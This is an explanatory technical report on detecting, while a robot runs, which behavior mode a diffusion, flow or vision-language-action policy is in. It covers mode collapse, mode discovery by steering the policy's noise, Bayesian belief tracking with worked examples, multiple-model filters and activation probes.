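# Detecting which behavior mode a robot policy is in while it runs

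## Generative robot policies and what counts as a behavior mode

A robot policy is a learned program that turns what a robot senses, usually camera images and joint positions, into what it does next. Many policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task, often a few hundred times, and a neural network learns to reproduce the recorded actions from the recorded observations. Because people do the same task in different ways, some demonstrations may go around an obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a network trained on both may do either. It may also reach for the wrong object or repeat a pattern of movement that ends in failure. Runtime mode detection is the attempt to identify, while the robot is still moving, which of these behaviors the policy is carrying out.

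### From noise to motion

The simplest way to imitate demonstrations is regression, which outputs a single best guess at the demonstrated action. It works poorly when demonstrations disagree. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Physical AI* that a squared-error penalty pulls the guess toward the mean of the demonstrations. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the mean can lead straight into it.

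A generative policy samples its action from a learned distribution instead. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted a technique best known from image generation. The policy takes in the last few observations, O. It then draws a block of Gaussian random numbers in the shape of an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions, such as the next sixteen target positions of the gripper. A network estimates how much of the block is noise, the sampler removes part of that estimate, and the two operations repeat K times until a usable chunk remains:

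Aᵏ⁻¹ = α · (Aᵏ − γ · ε(O, Aᵏ, k) + a little fresh noise)

Here ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and α and γ are constants from a preset schedule. To train the network, the programmer adds known noise to a chunk from a demonstration and penalizes the squared error in the network's estimate of that noise.

Flow matching also turns noise into an action chunk, but along a smoother path. Training draws a straight line from a noise sample w to a demonstrated chunk a, with points (1 − τ)w + τa for τ between 0 and 1, and the network learns the velocity a − w along it. At run time the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the learned velocity from τ = 0 to τ = 1 in a few steps. *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) writes both diffusion and flow policies as one function, a = G(s, w), where s is the robot's situation and w the noise. (Papers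 often use z for the noise, but below, z means the mode.) *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) notes that in a flow policy, w determines the chunk once the context, the network and the solver settings are fixed. The diffusion sampler above also adds randomness during sampling.

The robot usually executes only the first part of a chunk before the policy takes a new observation, draws new noise and produces another chunk. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps at a time worked best on most of their tasks. Executing more steps made the robot slow to react, and executing fewer made consecutive actions less consistent. At eight steps per chunk, a rollout (one complete attempt at a task) of 300 steps involves about 38 independent draws of noise. The arm stays on its route mostly because the observation changes. Once the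 gripper is left of the obstacle, the demonstrations that started from there continue left, although the policy can still switch routes between chunks.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, also takes a written instruction as input. In the usual design, which Gao and colleagues describe, a large network pretrained on images and text turns the camera view and the instruction into an internal representation, and an action head generates the chunk from that representation, often by diffusion or flow matching. The instruction may affect the robot's behavior less than one would expect. *LangForce* (2026) reports a VLA that succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated kitchen tasks when trained without instructions, against 47.8% when trained with them. The training and test scenes were so alike that the image alone was mostly enough to identify the task. A monitor that assumes the robot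 is following its instruction could therefore be badly wrong.

### What a mode is

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full cup of tea across a table with a tall jug in the way. It can deliver the tea by passing the jug on either the left or the right. A person is sitting on the left with their hands resting on the table, and the left route takes the cup directly over them.

Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, supply a definition that fits this case. A behavior mode is a value of a discrete variable z, and each value has its own probability distribution over whole trajectories τ (the letter now stands for a sequence of states and actions):

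p(τ | z) = p(s₀) · ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, z) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

From left to right, the factors are the chance of the starting state, the chance that the policy picks each action given the current state and the mode, and the chance that each action leads to the next state. The same z appears in every action term, so a mode is a way of acting that stays consistent over many steps. For the cup, z = left gives a family of leftward paths, some wider and some tighter, and z = right gives a family of rightward paths.

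Left and right are *strategy modes*, valid ways to do the same task. *MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) uses another pair as a test task, grasping a cup by its handle or by its rim. Two policies that each succeed 90% of the time can reach the goal by different routes (*Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies*, 2026), so success rates tell you little about strategy.

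A *task mode* is the goal, target or phase that the policy is acting on. An arm that picks up the sugar bowl when the instruction was to bring the tea is in the wrong task mode, even if it picks up the bowl flawlessly. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) scores separately whether the robot grasped any object at all and whether it ended up holding the instructed one. A policy that does well only on the first score can pick things up but doesn't reliably pick the right thing.

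*Failure modes* are recognizable types of failing behavior, such as a missed grasp or a long spell without progress. The same failure mode can have different causes, so naming it doesn't diagnose the failure. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a gripper closes without securing a cup, and the cause could be an out-of-date estimate of the cup's position, an unsuitable grip, or a motion that came too late.

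One rollout can have a label of each kind. For example, the arm may be moving left, holding the wrong cup, and about to drop it. It therefore helps to label the strategy a rollout attempted whether or not it worked, as some of the experiments below do.

In statistics, "mode" has an older meaning, a peak of a probability density. Longhini and colleagues give two reasons not to identify behavior modes by counting peaks in the policy's distribution over its next action. The practical reason is that diffusion and flow policies offer no ready formula for that density. The more fundamental reason is that a robot arm with more joints than it strictly needs can produce nearly the same hand motion from quite different joint commands. For example, the arm may carry the cup along one path with its elbow high or low. This gives two peaks in the space of joint commands but only one mode, if the cup's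 path is what matters. If the elbow might sweep across the person's hands, its position belongs in the description of the motion, and high and low count as two modes. In information-theoretic terms, noise affects the next state only through the action, so the next state can carry no more information about the noise than the action does. It may carry less, because some differences between actions have no effect on the next state.

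The mismatch runs the other way too. Saied, Vernade and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies*, examined two current VLAs, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and GR00T N1.5, at 300 fixed observations each, and found that a single Gaussian, a distribution with just one peak, described their continuous actions well. One peak per decision doesn't rule out two routes. In a constructed example they let a point move by

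sₖ₊₁ = sₖ + μ(sₖ) + Gaussian noise

where μ(s) is the average step from position s. All 128 runs began at the same spot. Small random deviations early on grew, because μ pushed points slightly left of center further left and points slightly right further right, and the runs passed the obstacle on both sides. The evidence from a real VLA is thinner. A Gaussian version of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 packed lunches in two different orders from one starting scene, but only 3 of its 32 attempts succeeded, two in one order and one in the other.

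### The detection problem

At step t, a monitor uses the history so far, hₜ, to estimate P(zₜ | hₜ), the probability of each mode, and to detect when the mode changes. The subscript on z is there because a policy can switch modes during a run. The monitor also needs a way to detect behavior that fits none of the known modes.

Much of the research addresses the narrower question of whether a rollout will fail. Failure detection and mode detection need separate treatment because a rollout can succeed in a mode the person doesn't want. In the cup example, a perfect failure detector would raise no alarm while the tea passed over the person's hands, because that rollout is succeeding.

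The monitor can use four kinds of evidence. The observations show where the jug, the cup and the hands are. The activations, the vectors of numbers that the network's layers produce at each step, are available before the arm moves. Sampled actions show what the policy is about to do, and the monitor can draw extra samples at the same observation to see what else the policy might have done. The robot's motion shows the route most directly but is available last.

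How early a monitor can detect the mode depends on when the routes diverge. Jia and colleagues argue that in most tasks, multiple modes matter only at a few decision points, and behavior between those points is nearly deterministic. If chance determines the side only when the cup reaches the jug, a monitor can't predict the side when the robot lifts the cup and can only report that both are still possible.

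The measures of success mostly come from failure detection. In the definitions below, failure onset is the moment when the decisive mistake becomes apparent or an operator would step in.

| Measure | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of failed rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm |
| Early detection rate | The same share, counting only alarms at or before failure onset |
| False-alarm rate | Share of successful rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm |
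| AUROC | Chance that the monitor scores a random failure above a random success; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect |
| Lead time | Time between the alarm and the harm or failure it warns of |
| Accuracy per mode | Share of rollouts in a given mode that the monitor labels correctly |

AUROC is a limited measure because it doesn't by itself account for how early a monitor detects something. A monitor that recognizes a spill only after the tea is on the floor can still score a perfect 1. For the cup's route, the relevant lead time is measured back from the moment the cup is above the hands, not from the onset of failure.

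### Do policies really have several modes?

Detecting behavior modes assumes that a trained policy has more than one. In an early account, Chi and colleagues were confident that it does. They illustrated this with Push-T, a benchmark in which a round tool pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. When the tool could go around either side of the block, their diffusion policy chose left and right equally often and kept to one side within each rollout. Policies trained with older methods favored one side or failed to commit to either.

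Three years later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, reran this kind of test under stricter conditions. They set the block 180 degrees from its target, so that turning it clockwise or counterclockwise would work equally well, and paired every demonstration in each training batch with its mirror image. They trained ten policies that differed only in their random seed, and all ten collapsed to mostly one direction. On average, 97.6% of a policy's rollouts went its preferred way, and eight of the ten never went the other way in 50 attempts. The preferred direction varied with the seed, so the geometry did not determine it.

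Zhang and colleagues start their explanation with the random pairing of actions and noise in training. Robot actions have few dimensions, so a clockwise chunk and a counterclockwise chunk look much alike under heavy noise, and the network learns to output something close to their average. Small accidents of training can then tip the whole policy to one side. A good denoiser separates the two directions again as the noise fades. Zhang and colleagues built one directly from the demonstrations, without learning, and it produced both directions in roughly equal numbers. From 256 noise samples, it reached 174 distinct demonstrated chunks, compared with an average of 2.6 for the trained networks.

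The collapse was less complete on two tasks with four valid modes, where the standard policies lost one mode and kept the other three, though one of those appeared in only 6.7% of rollouts on the harder task. On two tasks with a real humanoid robot, every rollout used the same hand, but each result comes from a single training run. Matching noise to similar actions during training brought the Push-T split to 65/35 with no loss of performance. On the humanoid, it gave an even split between hands, but success fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on the other.

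Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) had already reached a similar view of flow policies in *Much Ado About Noising*. They sampled many actions at ambiguous moments and found that the samples formed single clusters. In Push-T, every sample went to one side. Executing the average of 64 samples lowered the Push-T score only from 0.97 to 0.95, though averaging should fail badly if half the samples point left and half right. Yet in a simulated kitchen, their policies completed the subtasks in many different orders, and policies with no sampling noise showed about as much variety, because the order depended on differences in the observations. Pan and colleagues suspect that demonstrations are too sparse to include conflicting actions at nearly the same observation, so the network learns to switch sharply from one behavior to another as the scene changes.

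Other policies keep several modes through sampling alone. Jia and colleagues trained a flow policy that recovered all four routes through a two-dimensional maze-like course. Longhini and colleagues pretrained a diffusion policy that took many routes through a field of obstacles. They counted 24 routes, and the policy had at least 80% success on 20 of them. Further training by reinforcement learning then removed most of these routes. Collapse is therefore common but not inevitable. The stage of training may also partly explain the 2023 result. Chi and colleagues showed rollouts from their best-performing checkpoint, and Zhang and colleagues saw the preference for one side grow as training went on.

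The arm with the tea would still need a monitor if its policy collapsed, because it could still go for the wrong target or fail. If the policy nearly always went right, the dangerous left route would be rare, and a monitor that always answered "right" could be correct in 97.6% of rollouts but miss every left turn. Accuracy therefore has to be measured separately for each mode. Fifty test runs without a left turn wouldn't show that the policy never goes left, since that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. And if the route depends on the scene, as in the simulated kitchen, placing a cup a few centimeters from its usual spot might send the arm over the person's hands.

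## Finding a policy's modes and tracking which one is active

Someone has to identify left and right as the modes before a monitor can report that the arm is probably going left. This is easy in the cup example, because anyone can see the two routes around the jug. It is harder for a policy with 24 routes through a field of obstacles, or one with behaviors nobody has thought to look for. A programmer can search for modes in the demonstrations or in the trained policy, and the two searches may find different modes.

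### Modes in the demonstrations

Von Hartz, Röfer and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Discrete-Time Gaussian Process Mixtures for Robot Policy Learning*, find modes by clustering whole demonstrations. They resample every demonstration to the same length, join its positions and orientations into one vector, and group the vectors that lie close together. They found k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centers, to be the most dependable method for the computation it requires. They don't need to know the number of modes in advance, because they run k-means with more and more centers and keep the version with the best Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra clusters.

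They tried this on four simulated tasks with obvious modes, such as opening any one of three drawers or wiping a desk in either direction. K-means recovered the modes in all four. DBSCAN, a faster method that links demonstrations within a fixed distance of each other, failed on the drawers. The drawer motions differed in only one dimension, and only in their second half. A monitor would also have trouble telling them apart during the first half, even with a good list of modes.

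Each cluster becomes a model of one mode, with an average pose and a spread around it at every time step. The mode's prior probability is its share of the demonstrations. For tasks with several stages, von Hartz and colleagues also count how often each mode in one stage leads to each mode in the next. For instance, when the robot hangs a cup on a rack with three free spokes, each spoke has a probability of one third at the alignment stage. After that, the cup always goes onto the spoke it is lined up with. New information about the scene can change these probabilities. If one route is beyond the robot's reach, its probability drops to zero and the others increase to make up the difference.

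This kind of policy has little need for mode detection, because the program first samples a mode and then follows that mode's average path. A diffusion or flow policy doesn't explicitly choose a mode. Clusters of demonstrations describe what people did, which may differ from what the policy learned, as it did for Zhang and colleagues' one-sided Push-T policies. Clustering the policy's own rollouts makes more sense for a monitor. Von Hartz and colleagues didn't test that, but the clustering step needs only trajectories, which can come from people or a policy.

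### Modes in the policy

Longhini and colleagues search the policy directly. Their method, Behavioral Mode Discovery, uses the fact that a generative policy's noise influences what the robot does. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) reports that replacing the usual random noise with one well-chosen constant vector improved frozen policies on 46 of 51 manipulation tasks. The choice of noise may therefore also be able to select which route the robot takes.

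One training rollout goes as follows:

1. The program draws a code z at random, say from 0, 1, 2 and 3, and keeps it for the whole rollout.
2. At each step, a small *steering policy* takes the robot's state and the code, and chooses the noise w.
3. The original policy, whose weights stay frozen, turns the state and the noise into an action, and the robot moves to a new state s.
4. A classifier, q(z | s), takes the new state and outputs a probability for each code.
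5. The steering policy receives the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z), where p(z) is the chance of drawing that code, here 1/4.

If the classifier cannot tell the codes apart, it gives the true code a probability of 1/4 and the reward is zero. The reward rises to ln 4, about 1.39, as that probability approaches 1. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the steering policy toward noise that makes the codes easy to tell apart, while the classifier keeps training on the resulting states. The frozen policy still produces every action, so steering can only bring out behavior it is already capable of. Longhini and colleagues start with short rollouts and lengthen them as training proceeds, because a new steering policy has trouble keeping its behavior consistent for long.

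The average reward has a precise meaning. Mutual information, I(Z; S), measures how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the code, and it satisfies

I(Z; S) = E[log p(z | s) − log p(z)] ≥ E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)]

where E is an average over codes and visited states. The true probabilities p(z | s) are unknown, so the classifier stands in for them. An imperfect classifier can only lower the average, which makes the right-hand side an underestimate of the information.

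Longhini and colleagues checked the information estimate on a task in which a point moves from the center of a plane to a goal. They trained three policies, on demonstrations with one, two and four goals respectively, and gave the method four codes each time. They measured the estimate and the classifier's loss, the average of −log q(z | s), over 1,024 steered rollouts per policy.

| Goals in the demonstrations | Information estimate | Classifier loss | Sum | Information if the classifier identified every goal |
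|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 1.40 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 1.39 | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |

The sums are all close to ln 4 because, with four equally likely codes, the estimate is ln 4 minus the loss. The rise in information and the fall in loss are therefore the same result, and neither confirms the other. It is still a good result, because the classifier could do no better than guess with one goal but gave the true code a probability of about 0.72 (a geometric average) with four. Part of the remaining loss probably comes from the start of each rollout, when the point is near the center and its position is almost no help in predicting where it will end up.

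Longhini and colleagues built all this to preserve modes during fine-tuning, not to monitor a robot. They tested the classifier on rollouts in which the steering policy used a known, fixed z from start to finish. In ordinary use, a policy has no steering and draws fresh noise for each chunk. Their results suggest that q(z | s) could monitor such a policy too, but this is an inference and could be wrong. The steering policy was rewarded for reaching states that were easy to classify, so unsteered rollouts may be harder to classify. They may also change route halfway, which a fixed z discourages.

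In one mildly encouraging experiment, they fine-tuned a policy that lifts a peg from either end, then removed the steering and went back to random noise. One version still used both ends, and its success averaged over the two modes fell only from 99% to 94%. So the modes can survive without steering, at least after that training. But they identified the modes with a rule in the simulator and didn't check whether the classifier would have given the same labels. A simple test would be to run the policy without steering, label each route from the motion, and compare that label with the classifier's output at every step.

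A monitor could try to infer the mode directly from the noise, without a classifier. *MOSS* (2026) tested this on an ordinary flow policy, using the noise that generated its first chunk to predict its route. The noise for different modes had different averages but overlapped heavily. Noise centered on the average for mode 1 produced mode 1 in 62% of rollouts, and noise centered on the average for mode 4 produced mode 4 in 56%. The noise is therefore a useful hint about the mode, but a poor basis for stopping a robot. Later draws also matter, because fresh noise can send the next chunk toward a different mode (*Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies*, 2026).

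The method doesn't name the codes it discovers, either. Longhini and colleagues trained it three times on a four-legged robot that could walk to any of four goals. Two runs found all four goals, but no code number led to the same goal in both. The third run assigned two codes to one goal and missed another. Someone therefore has to watch sample rollouts after each training run and record what each code means, such as 0 for left and 1 for right. Allowing more codes than the expected number of modes also helps. In one fine-tuning test with four goals, four codes preserved only three of them, while eight codes preserved all four under one of the two training methods tried.

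### How fine-tuning outdates the list

Developers often use reinforcement learning to raise the success rate of a policy that learned from demonstrations. This training can remove modes, as it did for the policy with 24 routes through the obstacles, a task called Avoid. Longhini and colleagues counted the routes on which the policy succeeded at least 80% of the time, averaged over three training runs:

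| Fine-tuning | Overall success | Routes, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 20 |
| DPPO, which retrains the diffusion network | 100% | 6.3 |
| DSRL, which trains a new way of choosing the noise | 100% | 2 |
| Residual policy, which adds a small correction to each action | 98% | 1 |
| The same three methods plus the mode-discovery reward | 94–100% | 7.3–10 |

This count can exclude routes that still occur now and then but have become unreliable. But the rollouts also became far more concentrated on a few routes. Longhini and colleagues suspect this happened because training favored shorter routes. Even with their reward for preserving modes, the policies lost half of the original 20 or more routes.

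Fine-tuning doesn't always eliminate modes. On a simple reaching task with two modes, all the methods kept both. In a simulated kitchen, however, every method without the mode-discovery reward ended up with a single order of subtasks, starting with the kettle. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) also found that fine-tuning lost modes in a toy task that rewarded all modes equally. DSRL collapsed to one mode immediately, and DPPO gradually settled on a subset. The paper's own method limits how far training can move the policy from its original behavior. The policy kept its modes when this limit was tight but collapsed to a single mode when it was loose.

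Suppose the left route in the cup example is slightly shorter and the developer fine-tunes the policy for speed. A monitor using the old list of modes might still start by treating both routes as equally likely, even though the arm now goes left nearly every time. Its classifier may also be out of date. In one variant of the peg-lifting experiment, Longhini and colleagues stopped updating the classifier and the steering policy while the main policy trained. Success fell to zero. They attribute this to states unlike any in the classifier's training data, which made the classifier's output uninformative. The failure happened during training, so it doesn't show how well a monitor would work, but it is a good reason to repeat mode discovery after every round of fine-tuning.

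### Adding up evidence over time

The classifier q(z | s) scores one state at a time. Early in a turn, a single state may favor left only slightly, but several such states in a row make a stronger case. A *hidden Markov model* is a standard way to combine them. It has a fixed set of hidden modes, known probabilities of moving from one mode to another at each step, and a probability of each possible observation given the active mode. The monitor repeats two operations:

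predicted(z) = Σ over z′ of P(z | z′) · belief(z′)

belief(z) = P(observation | z) · predicted(z) / (the same product summed over all modes)

The prediction allows for a mode switch since the last step, and the update gives more weight to the modes that best fit the new observation. A classifier can supply the evidence if the monitor divides the classifier's output for each mode by that mode's prior probability. With two equally likely modes, an output of 60% for left counts as evidence of 1.5 to 1 in favor of left.

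Take the arm with the tea, and suppose left and right start out equally likely. The monitor updates once per chunk, every 0.4 seconds, which corresponds to eight actions at 20 per second. The policy has a 2% chance of switching routes at each step. The arm is in fact going left, and each observation favors left by 1.5 to 1. The first update raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.6. Before the next observation, the chance of a switch lowers it slightly:

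0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.596

and the observation then raises it again:

(1.5 × 0.596) / (1.5 × 0.596 + 0.404) ≈ 0.689

The table compares this monitor with one that rules out switching.

| Steps | Seconds | Belief in left, 2% switching | Belief in left, no switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.820 | 0.835 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| 11 | 4.4 | 0.952 | 0.989 |
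| 20 | 8.0 | 0.961 | 0.9997 |

With 2% switching, the belief passes 0.95 after 11 steps, or 4.4 seconds, then levels off near 0.96, where each observation adds as much confidence as the chance of a switch takes away. An alarm set at 0.99 would never go off, however long the arm went left. For the belief to level off at 0.99, each observation would have to favor left by about 3 to 1, or the chance of switching would have to be about 0.5% per step. Real observations vary, and a single one that favored left by a little over 6 to 1 could lift the belief from its plateau past 0.99, but it would be unwise to rely on getting one in time.

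The monitor that rules out switching looks better in the table, but it responds more slowly when the arm changes its route. Suppose the arm goes left for 20 steps and then right. After the change, the monitor without switching needs 20 steps to return to even odds and 28 steps (11.2 seconds) to reach 0.95 for right. The monitor with 2% switching passes even odds after 6 steps and reaches 0.95 after 17 (6.8 seconds). *CADeT* (2026), a system in which a robot manipulates soft tissue indirectly, tracks three ways in which the tissue may transmit the robot's motion. It has no explicit model of transitions between them and relies on later observations to shift the belief when the contact changes. That is reasonable for modes that persist and produce clear evidence. For a policy that draws new noise every 0.4 seconds, the developer would do better to measure the switching rate in test rollouts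 and use it in the monitor.

Detection time also depends on the starting odds. If the arm goes left in only 2.4% of test rollouts, a monitor that rules out switching needs 17 steps of the same evidence, rather than 8, to reach a belief of 0.95 that the arm is going left. The rare, dangerous route is then the slowest to detect, so a developer might set the alarm to trigger at a much lower belief.

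Von Hartz and colleagues' mode models can illustrate evidence of 1.5 to 1, although they use those models to choose routes and not to monitor them. Suppose that at a given moment the leftward paths have an average sideways position, with a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, and the rightward paths have the same spread around another average. If the two averages are 1.8 centimeters apart and the gripper is exactly on the left one, the evidence for left is 1.5 to 1. If they are 6 centimeters apart, it is 90 to 1, and one observation is nearly enough to identify the route. The motion gives clear evidence only once the routes have separated, and by then the tea may be close to the person's hands. Earlier evidence would have to come from another source, such as a probe that reads the network's activations.

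The calculation also treats each observation as independent evidence, but camera images taken 0.4 seconds apart can be nearly identical. If a shadow makes the arm look further left than it is, successive images add the same error to the sum. The belief can then reach 0.95 even though the monitor is right much less than 95% of the time.

### Filters on working robots

Most robot experiments with these methods track task phases or types of physical contact, rather than the strategies of a learned policy. They still show how fast and accurate tracking can be when the evidence is good.

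In *Fast, Robust, and Versatile Event Detection through HMM Belief State Gradient Measures*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2017) monitored a two-armed Baxter robot during a pick-and-place task. The task's five phases, such as grasping the object and lifting it, are task modes in this report's terms. They trained a separate hidden Markov model for each phase on the gripper's pose and the forces at the wrist. At each moment, they picked the phase whose model showed the steepest rise in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the data so far. This method identified the phase correctly 98.4% of the time and detected the start of a phase with an average timing error of 1.84% of the phase's length.

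They also raised an alarm whenever the slope fell far below anything in the successful training runs. In five test runs they caused 14 disturbances, including missing objects, slipping grasps and collisions with people. The monitor caught all 14, with no false alarms in those runs or in five normal ones. A plain threshold on the log-likelihood caught 13, but more than half of its alarms were false. After the robot recovered from a collision, that threshold raised over ten more false alarms and kept the robot from continuing. The study used only five training runs and ten test runs of a single task, so the monitor's perfect score is weak evidence about its false-alarm rate.

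The slope depends almost entirely on the latest observation, so Luo and colleagues gained speed but gave up most of the accumulated evidence. This worked because grasping and lifting produce quite different readings at the wrist. If each observation favored one of the cup's routes by only 1.5 to 1, a monitor that judged each observation separately would never be more than 60% confident of the route.

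Some modes change how the robot moves, so how well an observation fits a mode also depends on quantities such as speed and force. The *interacting multiple model* filter handles this by running one Kalman filter for each mode. A Kalman filter predicts the next measurement, estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and updates its estimate of those quantities when the measurement arrives. A mode becomes more probable when its filter predicts well. An exact calculation would have to consider every possible sequence of modes, and two modes give over a million sequences after 20 steps. *Bayesian Filtering for Homography Estimation* (2023) explains that the interacting filter avoids this by keeping only one estimate per mode. Before each step, the filter for each mode starts from a blend of these estimates, weighted by the probability that each previous mode led to that mode.

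*Simultaneous Collision Detection and Force Estimation for Dynamic Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zhou, Di Cairano and colleagues, 2025) used such a filter to decide whether each leg of a four-legged robot was swinging freely, standing on the ground or hitting something. Ground contact pushes mostly upward on the foot and a collision pushes mostly sideways, so the direction of the force helps distinguish them. The model gave each mode an 80% chance of continuing from one time step to the next and ruled out direct changes between standing and collision.

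In simulation, the filter detected 85 of 89 collisions with one false alarm and an average delay of 14.79 milliseconds. The simplest alternative detected 74 and raised 69 false alarms. The best single-model alternative detected 84, with 4 false alarms and a slightly shorter delay. Tracking several modes therefore brought a modest gain over a well-tuned single filter. Zhou and colleagues also warn that badly chosen transition probabilities can delay detection, as happens with the monitor without switching in the cup example.

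The results are much worse when the modes resemble each other. In *Online identification of skidding modes with interactive multiple model estimation*, Salvi, Ala and colleagues (2024) drove a wheeled robot over crushed concrete, grass and asphalt. The filter recognized crushed concrete in under 5 seconds. It took much longer on grass and asphalt, and it confused the surfaces toward the end of the runs, when the robot was driving almost straight. The surfaces' effects were distinct in sharp turns but hardly differed on a straight line.

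In another experiment, Salvi and colleagues wrapped some of the wheels in plastic to make them skid. The filter took almost 10 seconds to detect a change in which wheels were skidding. It also nearly always classified a robot with no wrapped wheels as having all four wrapped, possibly because all the wheels have equal grip in both cases. Running the filter longer wouldn't necessarily fix such an error, because if two modes predict the same measurements, more measurements won't favor either one.

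The filter can sometimes separate modes that share the same average motion if they differ in variability. *Interacting Multiple Model Proprioceptive Odometry for Legged Robots* (2026) uses the same motion model for rolling and slipping feet but allows the slipping foot's velocity more random variation. A sudden large error then counts as evidence of slip. By analogy, a monitor might recognize a hesitating arm by its erratic movement, even if its average path looked normal.

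### Detecting a change without naming the mode

All these filters need a list of modes, but *Bayesian changepoint detection* can work without one. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep a probability for every possible length of time since the last abrupt change in the data. At each time step, the current stretch either grows by one step or resets to zero. A possible stretch gains probability if the observations in it predict the newest one well. If the newest observation fits none of the longer stretches, probability shifts to a reset.

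The number of possible stretches grows with every step, and so does the computation. *Learning Hybrid Object Kinematics for Efficient Hierarchical Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) lets the computation grow in its method for robots that handle objects with moving parts. The method looks for the times at which an object starts to move differently and matches each stretch to one of several candidate motion models. *ARCADE* (2025), which learns a robot's dynamics while the robot operates, limits the computation by keeping only the most probable histories of changes. After a change, it increases its uncertainty but keeps using some of what it learned earlier.

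In the cup example, such a detector could detect that the arm had left its smooth path to the right, even if the new behavior wasn't on the list of modes. It wouldn't show whether the tea was now heading for the person's hands. The arm also changes its motion for ordinary reasons, such as when it finishes lifting the cup and starts to carry it. If every change raised an alarm, the robot would stop at each new phase of the task. It is more practical to reset a mode filter to its starting odds when the detector finds a change, so that old evidence for the right-hand route doesn't delay recognition of the left-hand one.

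## Probes that read the mode from internal activations

A monitor that reads the policy's activations might detect the arm's route before the motion shows it. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that learns to predict one property from the activations while the policy stays fixed. Most probes for robots so far predict failure. A few identify the phase of the task or the type of failure, which comes closer to detecting a mode.

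### How to build a probe

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give a simple recipe. A programmer runs the policy on many recorded inputs, saves the activations at one layer, and labels each input with the property of interest, such as the gripper's height. The probe is a weighted sum,

ŷ = w · x + b

where x is the vector of activations, and training finds the weights w and the constant b that best fit the labels. For a yes-or-no property, a sigmoid function then turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. All this adds very little computation at run time. Buurmeijer and colleagues tried it on four VLAs and found that the robot's current state was generally easier to decode than its next action.

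Mode detection depends heavily on which layer the probe reads. In many VLAs, the noise enters only the action expert (also called the action head), not the large vision-language backbone that feeds it. If the scene allows either route and the next noise draw decides between them, a probe on the backbone can't predict the outcome, because its input is the same either way. A probe on the action expert could, though by then the action chunk itself is nearly ready to inspect.

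A layer produces one vector per token, and a token may represent an image patch, a piece of a word or part of an action. Most studies average these vectors into one, which keeps the probe small but can hide details. For example, if a cup fills three of several hundred image patches, a change in the cup barely affects the average.

A linear probe reads one step at a time, but a hidden Markov model could combine its outputs over a rollout. Alternatively, the probe itself can have memory. The usual choice is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that updates a vector of numbers at every step and learns what to keep from earlier steps. It could learn that a gripper closing on nothing for the third time is a bad sign, even if each attempt looks ordinary. But it has many more weights than a linear probe, so it can more easily memorize the training tasks.

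Test data that closely resemble the training data can make any probe look better than it is. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained linear probes on OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters, to recognize the last steps before a failure. A black rectangle covered part of the policy's camera image. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 at telling those last steps from other steps of failed rollouts, but the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

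They also set an alarm threshold that only 5% of steps in undisturbed runs exceeded. Because a rollout has hundreds of steps, the probe still raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed rollout. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed rollouts without the monitor, but a robot that stopped about three times per delivery would be of little use.

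### Task phase and the state of objects

Task phase seems to be fairly easy to decode. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used a linear classifier to distinguish four phases of a pick-and-place task in simulated houses that were not in its training data. Accuracy averaged over the phases was 92% using activations from the action expert and 86–87% using those from the backbone, compared with 25% for guessing. The labels depended on the gripper command, the object's height and whether the object was resting in its destination, so ordinary sensors might provide much of the same information. In the backbone, the direction of greatest variance followed the scene rather than the phase, so clustering the raw activations to find modes could group them by room instead.

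In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at each of OpenVLA's 33 layers to predict facts such as whether the bowl is on the plate, whether the gripper is holding the bowl, and which object the arm should move toward. Accuracy was above 90% at most layers. They also ran the probes live in simulation, with a display that showed each fact changing as the robot worked.

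A probe for the arm's next target would be very useful for detecting when an arm is heading for the sugar bowl. But Lu and colleagues collected only 50 rollouts, all successful, in which the robot always put one of two black bowls on the same plate. They acknowledge that this made the task easy. Accuracy can also overstate how well a probe works on labels that are rarely true. They kept labels that were true in as few as 1% of frames, where a probe that always predicts "false" is right 99% of the time.

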